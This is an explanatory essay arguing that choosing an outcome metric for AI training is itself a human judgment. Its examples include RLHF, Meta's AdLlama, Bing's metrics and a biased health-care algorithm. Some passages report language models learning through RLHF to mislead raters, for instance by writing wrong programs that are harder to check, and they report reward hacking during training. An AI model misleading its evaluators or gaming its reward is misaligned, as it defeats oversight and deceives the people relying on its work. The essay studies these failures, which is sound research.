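# Choosing an outcome metric as a form of human judgment in AI training

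## Human ratings, outcome metrics and the question between them

An outcome metric is a number computed from what happens after an AI system acts, such as sales, return visits or finished tasks. Developers can train a system to raise such a number instead of training it on people's ratings of its answers, the method used to train ChatGPT and most of its rivals. Some researchers, including David Silver and Richard Sutton, expect this change to let systems learn beyond the limits set by human evaluators. But someone still has to choose the metric, and choosing it well may not be easier than rating an answer well.

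Both methods are kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a system (the agent) acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward. Training makes actions that led to a high reward more likely, without anyone having to show the system a correct action. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a language model as the agent, and the environment as whatever responds to its text and returns the reward. If a trick produces more reward than the work the designers intended, the system tends to learn the trick, which researchers call reward hacking.

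### Training on ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, takes its reward from raters, people who judge a system's individual outputs. The model first writes two or more outputs for the same prompt. A rater compares two of them and marks the better one. From many such comparisons developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what a rater would prefer. It gives each output a score *r*, and under the usual assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B is

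$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 points means A wins about 88% of the time. In the last step, the language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an update rule shifts the language model towards text that scores well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Developers can then collect comparisons on the new outputs and repeat the process.

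*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) points out that a reward model is a kind of metric, because it takes in generated text and returns a quality score, as an evaluation metric does. Before researchers trained language models on human ratings, they rewarded text generators for sharing words with a reference text, and the models learned to produce clumsy strings that scored well. An outcome metric differs from those older metrics because it measures the effects of the text rather than the text itself.

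### What raters miss

RLHF works only as well as the raters can tell good work from bad. A capability gap exists when a system's work is too complex for the people overseeing it to judge reliably. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives three reasons why a person's feedback can go wrong. First, the person may not see everything the system did. In an early simulation, raters watched a video of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and some of them approved when the hand was merely in front of it. Second, the person may see everything but lack the competence to assess it, as with an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture. Third, a person who understands the behaviour perfectly may still be unable to put a number on how much they value it.

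*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure the gap in language models. It is now partly of historical interest, since it used small models from 2023 and later researchers found faults in its set-up. Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or only better at persuading raters. They distinguished three rewards. The oracle reward represents what developers truly want, in this case a correct answer. The human reward is the verdict of a rater with limited time. The training reward is an automatic imitation of that verdict, and only this reward is used in training.

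Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers each had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the second, a model wrote programs for algorithmic puzzles. Ten students of computing or electronics each had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. For 250 questions per task, raters judged outputs from the model before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one specific to the task and one trained on general chatbot preferences.

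| Setting | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. In programming, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so the students relied on writing tests. Some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote, including one that passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't putting in less effort.

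RLHF caused less of this than it seemed to, at least in the reading task. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that training had cut the passages so short that in 86 to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model never saw the passage. Because the model couldn't find the answer and the reward model couldn't check it, there was little for the model to learn except how to sound convincing. When they gave both models the full text, moved to a newer base model and asked for reasoning before the answer, accuracy after training reached 72%, where the original had stayed near 50%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

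But Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human raters. The programming result may be more reliable, because the cuts affected about a third of the prompts there, and they would be "somewhat surprised" if the faults explained most of the effect. Wen's team stood by its claim in a reply that appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. The team argued that many companies also train on shortened inputs, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated real raters, who have no time to check a long article.

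Before any RLHF, the readers were wrong more than 40% of the time on a question with two possible answers, where guessing would give 50% errors. This result depends much less on how the training went. Some of the errors came from the scoring, which counted "unsure" as a rejection, but three minutes was still plainly too little time.

More recent work supports the same view of raters but doesn't settle how strongly RLHF exploits them. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators relied on length, formality and the number of citations, which can hide factual errors. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) draws on a comparison of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM model families. In that comparison, versions adapted to follow instructions were correct more often, but they also declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. People overlooked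 some of those errors, particularly on difficult questions.

AI systems could do the judging instead. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested such judges on the work of AI research agents, and the best overall scores were 45.7% on reasoning, 54.5% on tool use and 47.5% on the quality of the final report. Scalable oversight, the wider search for ways to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors, has made progress in limited scenarios. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. The problem remains unsolved, so a reward that needs no rater looks attractive.

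### Training on what happens afterwards

Outcome training replaces the rater's verdict with an event. The system acts, software logs what happens in response, and a formula turns the log into a number used to update the model. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from Meta in enough detail to follow each step. Meta's model, AdLlama, suggests new wordings for advertisements that people have already written.

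Facebook users see an ad and click on it or don't. Clicks divided by views give the click-through rate. Advertisers had long tried out several texts with the same image, title and audience, so Meta's logs held many pairs of ads that differed only in wording. Jiang and colleagues marked the text with the higher rate in each pair as the preferred one and trained a reward model on the pairs. (They also tried to predict the click-through rate directly, but that version was worse at telling similar texts apart.) Then they trained the language model to maximise

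$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} - \alpha\,\mathrm{length}(y)$$

where *x* is the prompt with the advertiser's text, *y* is the new wording, *r* is the predicted appeal to clickers, KL measures drift from the starting model, and the last term is a charge for length, because the model tended to write ads that were too long. The weights β and α are settings that the team chose.

Apart from the length term, this is RLHF with a different source of preferences. A ten-week A/B test randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good examples. The AdLlama group had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (p = 0.0296) and created 18.5% more ad variations. The analysis centred on clicks, views and the number of ads, so the effect on purchases is unclear. Jiang and colleagues say in a footnote that purchases are the true goal. They used clicks as a proxy, a measurable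 substitute for that goal, because purchases are too sparse to give a steady signal.

Jiang and colleagues describe each click as a small piece of human feedback and place their method between RLHF and training on "verifiable rewards", which are given for answers that a machine can check. The comparison is fair within limits, but it conflates things that should be kept separate.

A checkable answer can be tested without waiting for anything to happen in the world. A proof checker, for example, accepts or rejects a proof. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for code, in which a model writes a program, the computer runs it against test cases, and the model revises it until it passes or reaches a limit. People are still involved, but earlier, when they design the tests. In Wen's programming task, the oracle reward was a set of about 34 tests per problem, which people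 had designed without a time limit. When Wen and colleagues trained directly on the oracle rewards, correctness rose and the raters' acceptance of wrong outputs grew much less than before. This reward was better because people had put more time into it beforehand.

A measured outcome, such as revenue or a click, is a fact about what other people or things did. Even when it is logged accurately, it can be a poor sign of what anyone wanted. One ad may get more clicks than another, but no checker verifies that it is the better ad.

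People can also report after the event, as when a customer says that the advice helped or a user presses a thumbs-up button. Such a report can draw on consequences that a rater could not have known. But reports are still opinions, with the weaknesses of opinions, even when they are averaged into a satisfaction score, and they come only from people who bother to give them. Chandna and colleagues have doubts about Wen's experiment, but they accept that training on feedback from users, as opposed to hired annotators, has already produced misleading behaviour in real products.

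Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) contrasts systems that people supervise step by step, on reasoning they can follow, with systems trained end to end on final results. One of its examples is an adviser on business decisions. If supervised on outcomes, the adviser learns which trades, product launches and hires look good in hindsight, based on business returns. If supervised on process, it learns to imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor before the results are known. A mixed version imitates people's choices but uses predicted long-term metrics to pick among options that look about equally good.

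Ought preferred process-based training for two reasons. Many important tasks, such as forecasts over decades, yield no outcomes in time to train on. And because nobody can write down an objective like "no side effects we would dislike if we understood them", developers use proxies, which a capable enough system will eventually game. Ought also conceded that end-to-end training had beaten more structured systems in vision and language. Its distinction between process and outcome differs from the one between ratings and outcome metrics. Ought counts a search engine trained on users' ratings as outcome-based because users rate the finished result. An outcome metric is a narrower category, since it requires something to have happened after the result left the system.

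### The thesis

Training on an outcome metric removes the human rater, but people still decide which outcome to measure, what counts as success and which side effects to watch. These earlier decisions are subject to the same limits of human judgment as ratings, and a mistake in one affects every update that follows.

AdLlama's makers had to make all three decisions. They chose clicks over purchases as the metric. They defined success as a higher click-through rate than another wording of the same ad, and in the A/B test they counted only ads that ask for an immediate response, not those meant to build brand awareness. Their penalty for length worked roughly like a guardrail metric, a number that needn't rise but must not fall past a set limit while another improves, except that they used a weight instead of a limit. They added the penalty because they saw that the ads were getting too long.

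Metric designers, usually working in a team, make these decisions. Whether they face the same capability gap as raters is a separate question, but a good part of their job involves Lang and Forré's third difficulty, putting an explicit number on what one values.

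## What outcomes reveal that raters cannot see

The best-known case for training on outcomes is Silver and Sutton's essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* links it to a 2019 essay in which Sutton argued that AI's biggest advances came much more from machines learning for themselves with huge computing power than from researchers' own insights. The newer essay applies a similar idea to rewards.

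### The ceiling argument

Silver and Sutton call a rater's verdict "human prejudgement". An expert reads a health assistant's advice, for example, and decides whether it is good before anyone has followed it. They contrast this with a grounded reward, which comes from an action's consequences and not from a person's advance opinion of it. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Raters judge an action before anyone knows its consequences.
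2. Their scores therefore record what they expect to happen.
3. Training on those scores makes a system favour whatever raters expect to work.
4. If a strategy would work better than raters expect, training steers the system away from it.
5. A grounded reward pays for such a strategy whether or not anyone saw its merit beforehand.
6. So a system with a grounded reward can find strategies that raters undervalue, and a system trained on ratings usually cannot.

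Silver and Sutton write that prejudgement "usually" leads to "an impenetrable ceiling" on rated systems. The "usually" is sensible, because people can often recognise a good idea that they would never have had themselves. Ratings can therefore take a system past what its raters can do, up to the limit of what they can recognise in advance. Silver and Sutton go too far when they write, later in the essay, that agents trained in this way cannot go beyond existing human knowledge.

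It also does not apply to every kind of human feedback. *RLHS* (2025) deals with chatbots that advise people on decisions, and points out that developers usually ask users how satisfied they are before the users know how the decision turned out. A chatbot can then score well by making users too optimistic. The paper proposes showing people (or a language model standing in for them) a simulated outcome before they give feedback. Silver and Sutton would accept that feedback as grounded if the outcome were real. One of their examples of grounded feedback is a person reporting whether a cake tasted good, as opposed to an expert judging the recipe.

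Silver and Sutton's evidence that a system can exceed the limits of human judgment comes mainly from games and mathematics. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play both games. AlphaProof, which works on formal mathematics, started from about a hundred thousand proofs and generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker. But nobody had to choose what to reward in these systems, because the rules of chess define a win and the rules of logic define a valid proof. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this difference when they contrast closed problems, which have "singular, precisely defined rewards", with open-ended ones, whose many possible rewards seem ill-defined. Outside games and proofs, their argument depends on the factual claim that experts are often wrong about what will work.

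### How often experts guess wrong

Companies that run many A/B tests have good data on how often people misjudge ideas, because each test compares someone's belief about an idea with what users then did. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that at Microsoft, where Kohavi's team built the testing platform, only about a third of the ideas tested improved the metric they were meant to improve.

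They found similar figures elsewhere. In his book *Uncontrolled*, Jim Manzi wrote that Google ran about 12,000 randomised experiments in 2009 and that about 10% of them led to business changes. Netflix, according to another book, considers 90% of what it tries to be wrong. Regis Hadiaris, who had run tests at the lender Quicken Loans for five years, said he could guess a result about 33% of the time. (It is hard to know what to make of that without knowing how many versions his tests compared.)

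Ten years later, *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collected the published success rates. A success is an idea that the company believes truly improved its overall evaluation criterion (OEC), the metric or weighted set of metrics used to decide which version wins. The last column shows the share of apparent wins that would be flukes if each test had an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement.

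| Source of the estimate | Ideas that succeeded | Apparent wins that are flukes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% |
| Avinash Kaushik, writer on web analytics | 20% | 11.1% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% |

The companies don't all count the same way, and Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer offer the rates only as ballpark figures. Manzi's 10% measures how often changes were adopted, and a company can decline to adopt a change that improved a metric.

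A low success rate doesn't prove bad judgment, either. If tests take little time and money, a sensible team will try long shots and expect most of them to fail. But long shots should mostly do nothing, and many of these ideas did harm, which the teams presumably didn't expect. Bytepawn's *Real-world experiments* cites a later talk on the Microsoft results, in which a third of ideas improved the metric, a third made no significant difference and a third made it significantly worse.

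These people were judging their own ideas, though, and an author's hopes are a poor substitute for a rater's opinion. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) comes closer to the situation that Silver and Sutton describe. It tested ideas for projects on language models that experts had scored in an earlier study. Some ideas came from human researchers and some from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Forty-three researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out one randomly assigned idea and wrote up the results in a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

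| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, before → after | Human ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | 4.91 → 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | 4.40 → 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 4.83 → 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | 4.60 → 3.97 |

Before anyone ran the experiments, the experts scored the AI's ideas higher on all four measures. Afterwards they scored the human ideas higher on all four. With only 43 projects, that final lead isn't statistically significant, but the larger drop in scores for the AI ideas is. Scores before and after were only weakly related in most cases, and the excitement scores for AI ideas had a moderately negative correlation. A developer who had used the first set of scores as a reward would have trained a system to produce more of the ideas that later disappointed. The ideas came from an old model, but *Budgeted Subset Refinement for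 Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) still takes the gap between the scores before and after the experiments as the starting point for its method.

The later scores are ratings too, but the reviewers gave them after seeing the results. This supports Silver and Sutton's point about timing, though people are still making the judgments.

All of this evidence shows experts overrating ideas, whereas the ceiling argument is about ideas that experts underrate. Companies rarely test ideas that everyone thinks are hopeless, so the data seldom include good ideas that experts dismissed. The weak correlations in Si's study suggest that experts err in both directions, and AlphaZero found good strategies that people had missed. Together, these findings make the ceiling plausible in ordinary work, but they don't establish how low it is.

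The flukes in Kohavi's table are a reminder that outcomes can mislead as well. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas and 100 of them really work. Its tests detect 80 of those. Of the 900 that don't work, about 2.5% will look like improvements by luck, which adds 22 or 23 false wins, or roughly 22% of the total. In general, if π is the share of ideas that don't work, α the chance that one of them looks like a win and 1 − β the chance of detecting a real improvement, the share of false wins is

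$$\frac{\alpha\pi}{\alpha\pi + (1-\beta)(1-\pi)}$$

Small tests make this much worse. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test in which a new web page supposedly raised conversions by 337%, with 82 visitors on one version and 75 on the other. They think the result is probably false, since detecting even a 10% improvement would have taken about 41,600 visitors per version. An outcome metric can correct an expert's opinion only when there are enough outcomes to give a reliable result.

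### Knowledge that no rater has

Raters judge too early, but Friedrich Hayek's work suggests another problem that would remain even if they waited. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued against central economic planning on the ground that no planner could ever have the necessary knowledge. Experts may hold most scientific knowledge, but much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship has room in its hold, and it is scattered among the people who deal with those things. They also use resources, in Hayek's words, "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know".

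His answer was the price system. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a new use for it, tin becomes more expensive and people everywhere use less of it. They don't need to know why, only how scarce tin has become compared with everything else, and they can learn that from the price.

Sales also depend on facts that raters cannot see. One customer buys a cheap kettle because hers broke this morning, and another leaves the page because he is saving for a holiday. A rater who scores the product description knows nothing about either customer, and neither would bother to explain. The sales figure includes both decisions, along with thousands of others. No rater could work out that total from the description, however carefully they read it, because it doesn't include the customers' circumstances.

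The comparison with Hayek has limits because he was writing about prices, which people respond to locally, using what they alone know. A sales total is collected centrally and leaves out the reasons behind each purchase. Hayek warned that this local knowledge "cannot enter into statistics", because statistics lump together cases that differ in ways that matter. A system trained on total sales learns that a description sold kettles, but not that many of the buyers needed a saucepan.

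Buyers also judge products in advance. A customer who orders a kettle has not yet boiled water in it, so she is prejudging it, which is what Silver and Sutton object to in raters. She has more reason than a rater to judge well, since she is spending her own money. Still, a sale is a grounded measure of selling and only an indirect measure of the product's quality. Returns and repeat purchases measure quality more directly, but they take longer.

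### A model trained on clicks

Meta's AdLlama, which rewrites advertisers' texts, is one of the few language models trained on a business outcome and tested live in a published study. Jiang and colleagues built its reward model from about 7 million pairs of ads. Each ad had at least 2,000 views, so its click-through rate reflected far more people than a panel of raters would include. They argue that the rate is therefore less noisy than labels from a handful of annotators, and that it is also closer to what advertisers want.

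Even so, the reward model picked the more successful of two unfamiliar texts only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Predicting clicks from wording is evidently very hard, but a small edge is useful when a system can apply it to hundreds of thousands of ads.

The live test ran from 16 February to 25 April 2024 and compared AdLlama, used by 17,217 advertisers, with the imitation model, used by a control group of 17,632. The imitation model had learned from ads that a larger language model and contractors rewrote according to instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question", which are a fair sample of what people believe makes a good ad. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate of about 3.3% instead of 3.1%, a relative gain of 6.7%. Views per advertiser did not change, so the gain came from more people clicking.

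The size of the gain is uncertain. The standard error that Jiang and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval from a little under 1% to about 13%. A simpler comparison that did not adjust for each advertiser's past results gave 3.04% and 3.44%. All the researchers were current or former Meta employees, and nobody outside the company could easily repeat the experiment.

The AdLlama test is good evidence that training on an outcome can improve that outcome in practice. It is weaker evidence about how much outcome training can achieve, partly because the control model learned from examples rather than ratings, so the test didn't compare outcome training with RLHF. AdLlama also learned from a fixed record of ads that people had written and never tried new wordings during training. Jiang and colleagues name this as a limitation, since experimenting might let a system discover approaches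 that nobody had used.

Although the clicks came from thousands of Facebook users, the team still needed raters to help decide when to stop training. After a certain number of steps, the reward model's scores kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant, a case of reward hacking. To choose which version of the model to keep, the team used a second reward model trained on different data and had a few people compare a small number of ads.

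### Finding means and choosing ends

Testing can show which action produces a result, but not whether that result was the right one to want. An experiment estimates E[*M* | *a*], the average value of a metric *M* when the system takes action *a*, and training looks for the action that makes this average highest. Someone has to choose *M* first. The same actions may rank differently under another metric *N*, and collecting more data will only make both rankings more certain.

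When someone searches for "Mahjong", a search engine could rank first either Wikipedia or a site where people can play the game. Kohavi and colleagues write that an experiment can decide objectively between them, "provided there is agreement" on the overall evaluation criterion. Agreement can be hard to reach because plausible metrics may conflict. A bug at Bing, for example, once raised revenue per user while making the search results worse.

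Hayek's argument may apply to ends as well as means, because purchases express to some extent what people want. This gives sales figures a real advantage over a rater's guess at other people's wishes. But the figures record what people chose from what they were offered, at the prices they faced. Before using the figures, designers have to decide whether a system should serve those choices or the ones people would make after a month with the product.

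Silver and Sutton's own examples show how much the choice of metric leaves open. For a user who wants to get fitter, they suggest a reward that combines resting heart rate, sleep and activity. A system that learned from these signals might well find a routine that works better for this user than anything a trainer would recommend. This is the benefit they promise, and it's a large one. But resting heart rate can fall for reasons unrelated to fitness (beta blockers, a common heart medicine, lower it), and a week of early runs may increase activity but reduce sleep. Heart-rate data can't determine how much sleep an extra run is worth, and the answer differs between someone training for a race and someone recovering from an illness.

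Choosing a metric takes human judgment even in their example from materials science, which involves only physical measurements. An agent searching for a stronger material could use tensile strength or Young's modulus as its reward. Tensile strength is the pull a material can take before it breaks, and Young's modulus is its stiffness. Window glass is about as stiff as aluminium but far easier to break. Both measurements are exact, but an agent trained on one would look for different materials from an agent trained on the other. The right choice depends on what somebody plans to build.

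Silver and Sutton propose exam results as an outcome measure for language learning. These could show that a method teachers dislike gets students through the exam faster. But people set the exam and often mark it, so human raters are still involved, judging the student instead of the lessons.

Researchers could measure how well exam marks predict someone's ability to hold a conversation, and if the marks predict it badly, a designer can look for a better test. Outcomes can help a designer choose a metric in this way, but only after somebody has decided that conversation is what matters. Another student may need the certificate for a visa and have no interest in conversation.

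To address this difficulty, Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' feedback adjust the reward over time, though they say "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". Outcomes can teach people that they wanted the wrong thing. A student who passes her Spanish exam and then can't follow her in-laws at dinner learns that passing the exam was the wrong goal, but she learns it from the dinner, which nobody was scoring.

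## Choosing which outcome to measure

The student who passed her Spanish exam had picked the wrong goal, but even a designer with the right goal has to make several more decisions to turn it into a number. For example, the owners of a search engine may want people to find what they are looking for. Software can't log that directly, so the designers have to decide what quality they are after (speed, accuracy, trustworthy sources), which observable event will stand in for it, what unit to count that event in, whose behaviour to include and how long to keep watching.

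### From a goal to a number

Craswell and Radlinski, researchers at Microsoft's search engine Bing, give an example of how much the choice of observable event matters. Someone who types "florida songs" may want songs about Florida or songs by the rapper Flo Rida. Trained raters have trouble guessing which. Only the searcher knows, so clicks are better evidence of what people meant. But a searcher who lands on an abandoned health blog may be content with it and never learn that a medical institute had a better page. Raters with written guidelines can catch that error, which mostly doesn't show up in clicks. Bing used both raters and clicks. A designer who rewards clicks alone has decided that misjudging what searchers meant is a worse error than missing a better page.

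Harry Shum, who ran research and development at Bing, wrote in an introduction to their post that the choice of measure strongly affects the results once the learning system is powerful enough. He found this surprising, but there is a plausible reason. A weak search engine returns many pages that are bad by any measure, so any sensible measure will help improve it. Once those pages are gone, more of the remaining changes will make the results better by one measure and worse by another.

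Even when everyone agrees to measure clicks, the number of clicks and the click-through rate can lead to opposite conclusions. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a test on Microsoft's MSN home page that moved a block of links from near the bottom to a higher position. Clicks on the block rose by 74%, but its click-through rate fell by 40%. The rate fell only because the page displayed the block three times as often. Revenue also rose, and the team counted the change as a success. A system trained to raise the block's click-through rate would have learned to leave it near the bottom, where only keen readers scroll.

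A rate also depends on how designers average it. Suppose one reader sees 100 links and clicks 10, while another sees 2 and clicks 1. The average of their personal rates is 30%, but their pooled rate is 11 clicks out of 102, or about 11%. The first method gives each person equal weight, and the second gives more weight to heavy users. Dmitriev and colleagues prefer the first, mainly for statistical reasons, but the choice also affects how much each person's clicks count.

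An outcome metric can leave out some of the people a change affects. Google tests changes to its search advertising by assigning users at random, and Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, point out that such tests cannot capture the effects on advertisers or publishers. In an internal Google document that the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) released, staff worried that successive pricing changes might add up until advertisers moved their budgets elsewhere "on timeframes we can't track".

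The period over which an outcome is measured can be wrong even when the records are accurate. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) retell a case that Human Rights Watch reported from Britain's Universal Credit, a benefit that depends on the claimant's monthly income. The system added up a claimant's wages over a month that began when they made the claim. If someone received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could be recorded correctly but fall into the same month, so the person would appear to have earned £2,000 that month.

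### Construct validity

Jacobs and Wallach borrow their terms from the social sciences. A construct is something researchers want to measure but cannot observe, such as socioeconomic status, a teacher's effectiveness or satisfaction with search results. Researchers operationalize a construct by choosing a rule for estimating it from things they can observe, such as income or test scores. Construct validity is the extent to which the resulting numbers capture the construct and are useful for their purpose. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, each a question about the measure.

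| Aspect | Question |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the numbers look plausible? |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct, and only that? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing that have proved sound? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something else by accident? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? |
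| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers have good reason to believe about the construct? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? |

A measure is reliable if it gives similar results for similar inputs. One respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 under a model based on pupils' test results, and 96 the next year. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, so the model was probably unreliable. Metrics computed from millions of logged events are usually reliable, which can make them look better than they are, because a reliable metric can still measure the wrong thing.

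Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree that people have to argue for case by case. Income is a tolerable substitute for socioeconomic status when comparing chief executives with baristas, but a poor one for a wealthy artist who earns little. The same question arises when an AI system does the scoring, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses the same framework to examine language models that judge other models' output.

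### The Bing bug

The bug that raised Bing's revenue while spoiling its search results is a good case because the people involved worked out exactly what had gone wrong. They needed an overall evaluation criterion (OEC) to judge new ideas. Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. In the experiment with the bug, distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%.

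Bing users who hadn't found an answer searched again. The ads also looked more relevant next to such bad results, so users clicked on them more often. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere. Treating more searches and ad clicks as success would have meant making Bing's results worse on purpose.

They then looked at what the query count consists of. Bing's share of searches was its own distinct queries in a month divided by those on all search engines. Bing could easily measure its own queries, and these are the product of three factors:

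$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity.

Users per month can't be part of the OEC because the experimenters in an A/B test decide how many people see each version. The number therefore reflects the design of the test, not the quality of the search results. Kohavi and colleagues assume that a better search engine will eventually attract more users, but an A/B test can't show this.

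Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back. Kohavi and colleagues made this a key component of Bing's OEC.

Queries per session should usually fall as a search engine improves, because a good one answers people quickly. But people also stop searching when they give up, so a fall is good only if they have finished what they came to do, and checking this requires a rule for recognising a finished task. The total number of queries is the number of sessions multiplied by the queries per session, so it combines a factor that designers want to raise with one that they mostly want to lower.

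The choice of outcome to measure can change which version wins. In an invented example, version A works properly, and version B has a fault that makes people search again.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sessions per user in the first month | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Queries per session | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Queries per user in the first month | 10.0 | 11.04 |

B has about 10% more queries per user, and A has about 4% more sessions per user. Both calculations are correct and use the same logs. Suppose that B's users keep visiting less often, so that their sessions fall by another 4% each month while A's stay level. In the fourth month B's users make fewer queries than A's, and by the end of the sixth they have made fewer in total since the start. A designer who chose queries over sessions as the metric would pick the wrong version unless the test ran for months.

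Sessions per user is a better metric, but it is still a proxy, because someone who follows a bad recipe and returns an hour later to find another has started a new session. Kohavi and colleagues would rather have counted tasks per user, but they had no good way to identify tasks. They also advised against using revenue per user as an overall evaluation criterion without other constraints, so designers have to decide how to weigh revenue against users' experience.

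The faulty results were obviously bad, even without a metric. A system trained to increase queries per user might make people search twice in a less obvious way, such as by giving nearly complete answers.

### Changing only the target

In the Bing case, a product fault revealed that the metric was flawed. A study of American health care separates the effect of the metric from other factors more cleanly, because the researchers could change the target and keep everything else the same.

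Many health systems run programmes that offer patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to find the patients who would benefit most. One widely used algorithm used a year of insurance records to predict the cost of each patient's care the following year, on the assumption that the patients who cost most need the most help. This was ordinary prediction, not reinforcement learning, but the target is similar to a reward in that training improves performance on it, whatever the designers hoped it would represent.

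Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm was fair as a forecast of costs, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. But at the 97th percentile of scores, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients (4.8 on average, against 3.8).

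Black patients receive less care than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination. Because of this gap, even an accurate forecast of cost underestimates how ill Black patients are relative to White patients. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

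That simulation used illnesses that a real algorithm would have had to predict, so Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new algorithms. All three used the same records and method, and none used race. They differed only in the outcome they were trained to predict. The table describes the patients whom each algorithm placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Target of training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
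|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm was best at predicting the outcome it was trained to predict, though none was bad at predicting the others. On accuracy alone, a designer could have defended any of the three, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first algorithm to the last.

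In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, cost lacks content validity as a measure of need because it also reflects access to care. It lacks discriminant validity too, because it varies with race in a way that illness doesn't explain. Checking for convergent validity might have been falsely reassuring. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, but it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost, so a good result could not have revealed the problem with using cost to measure need.

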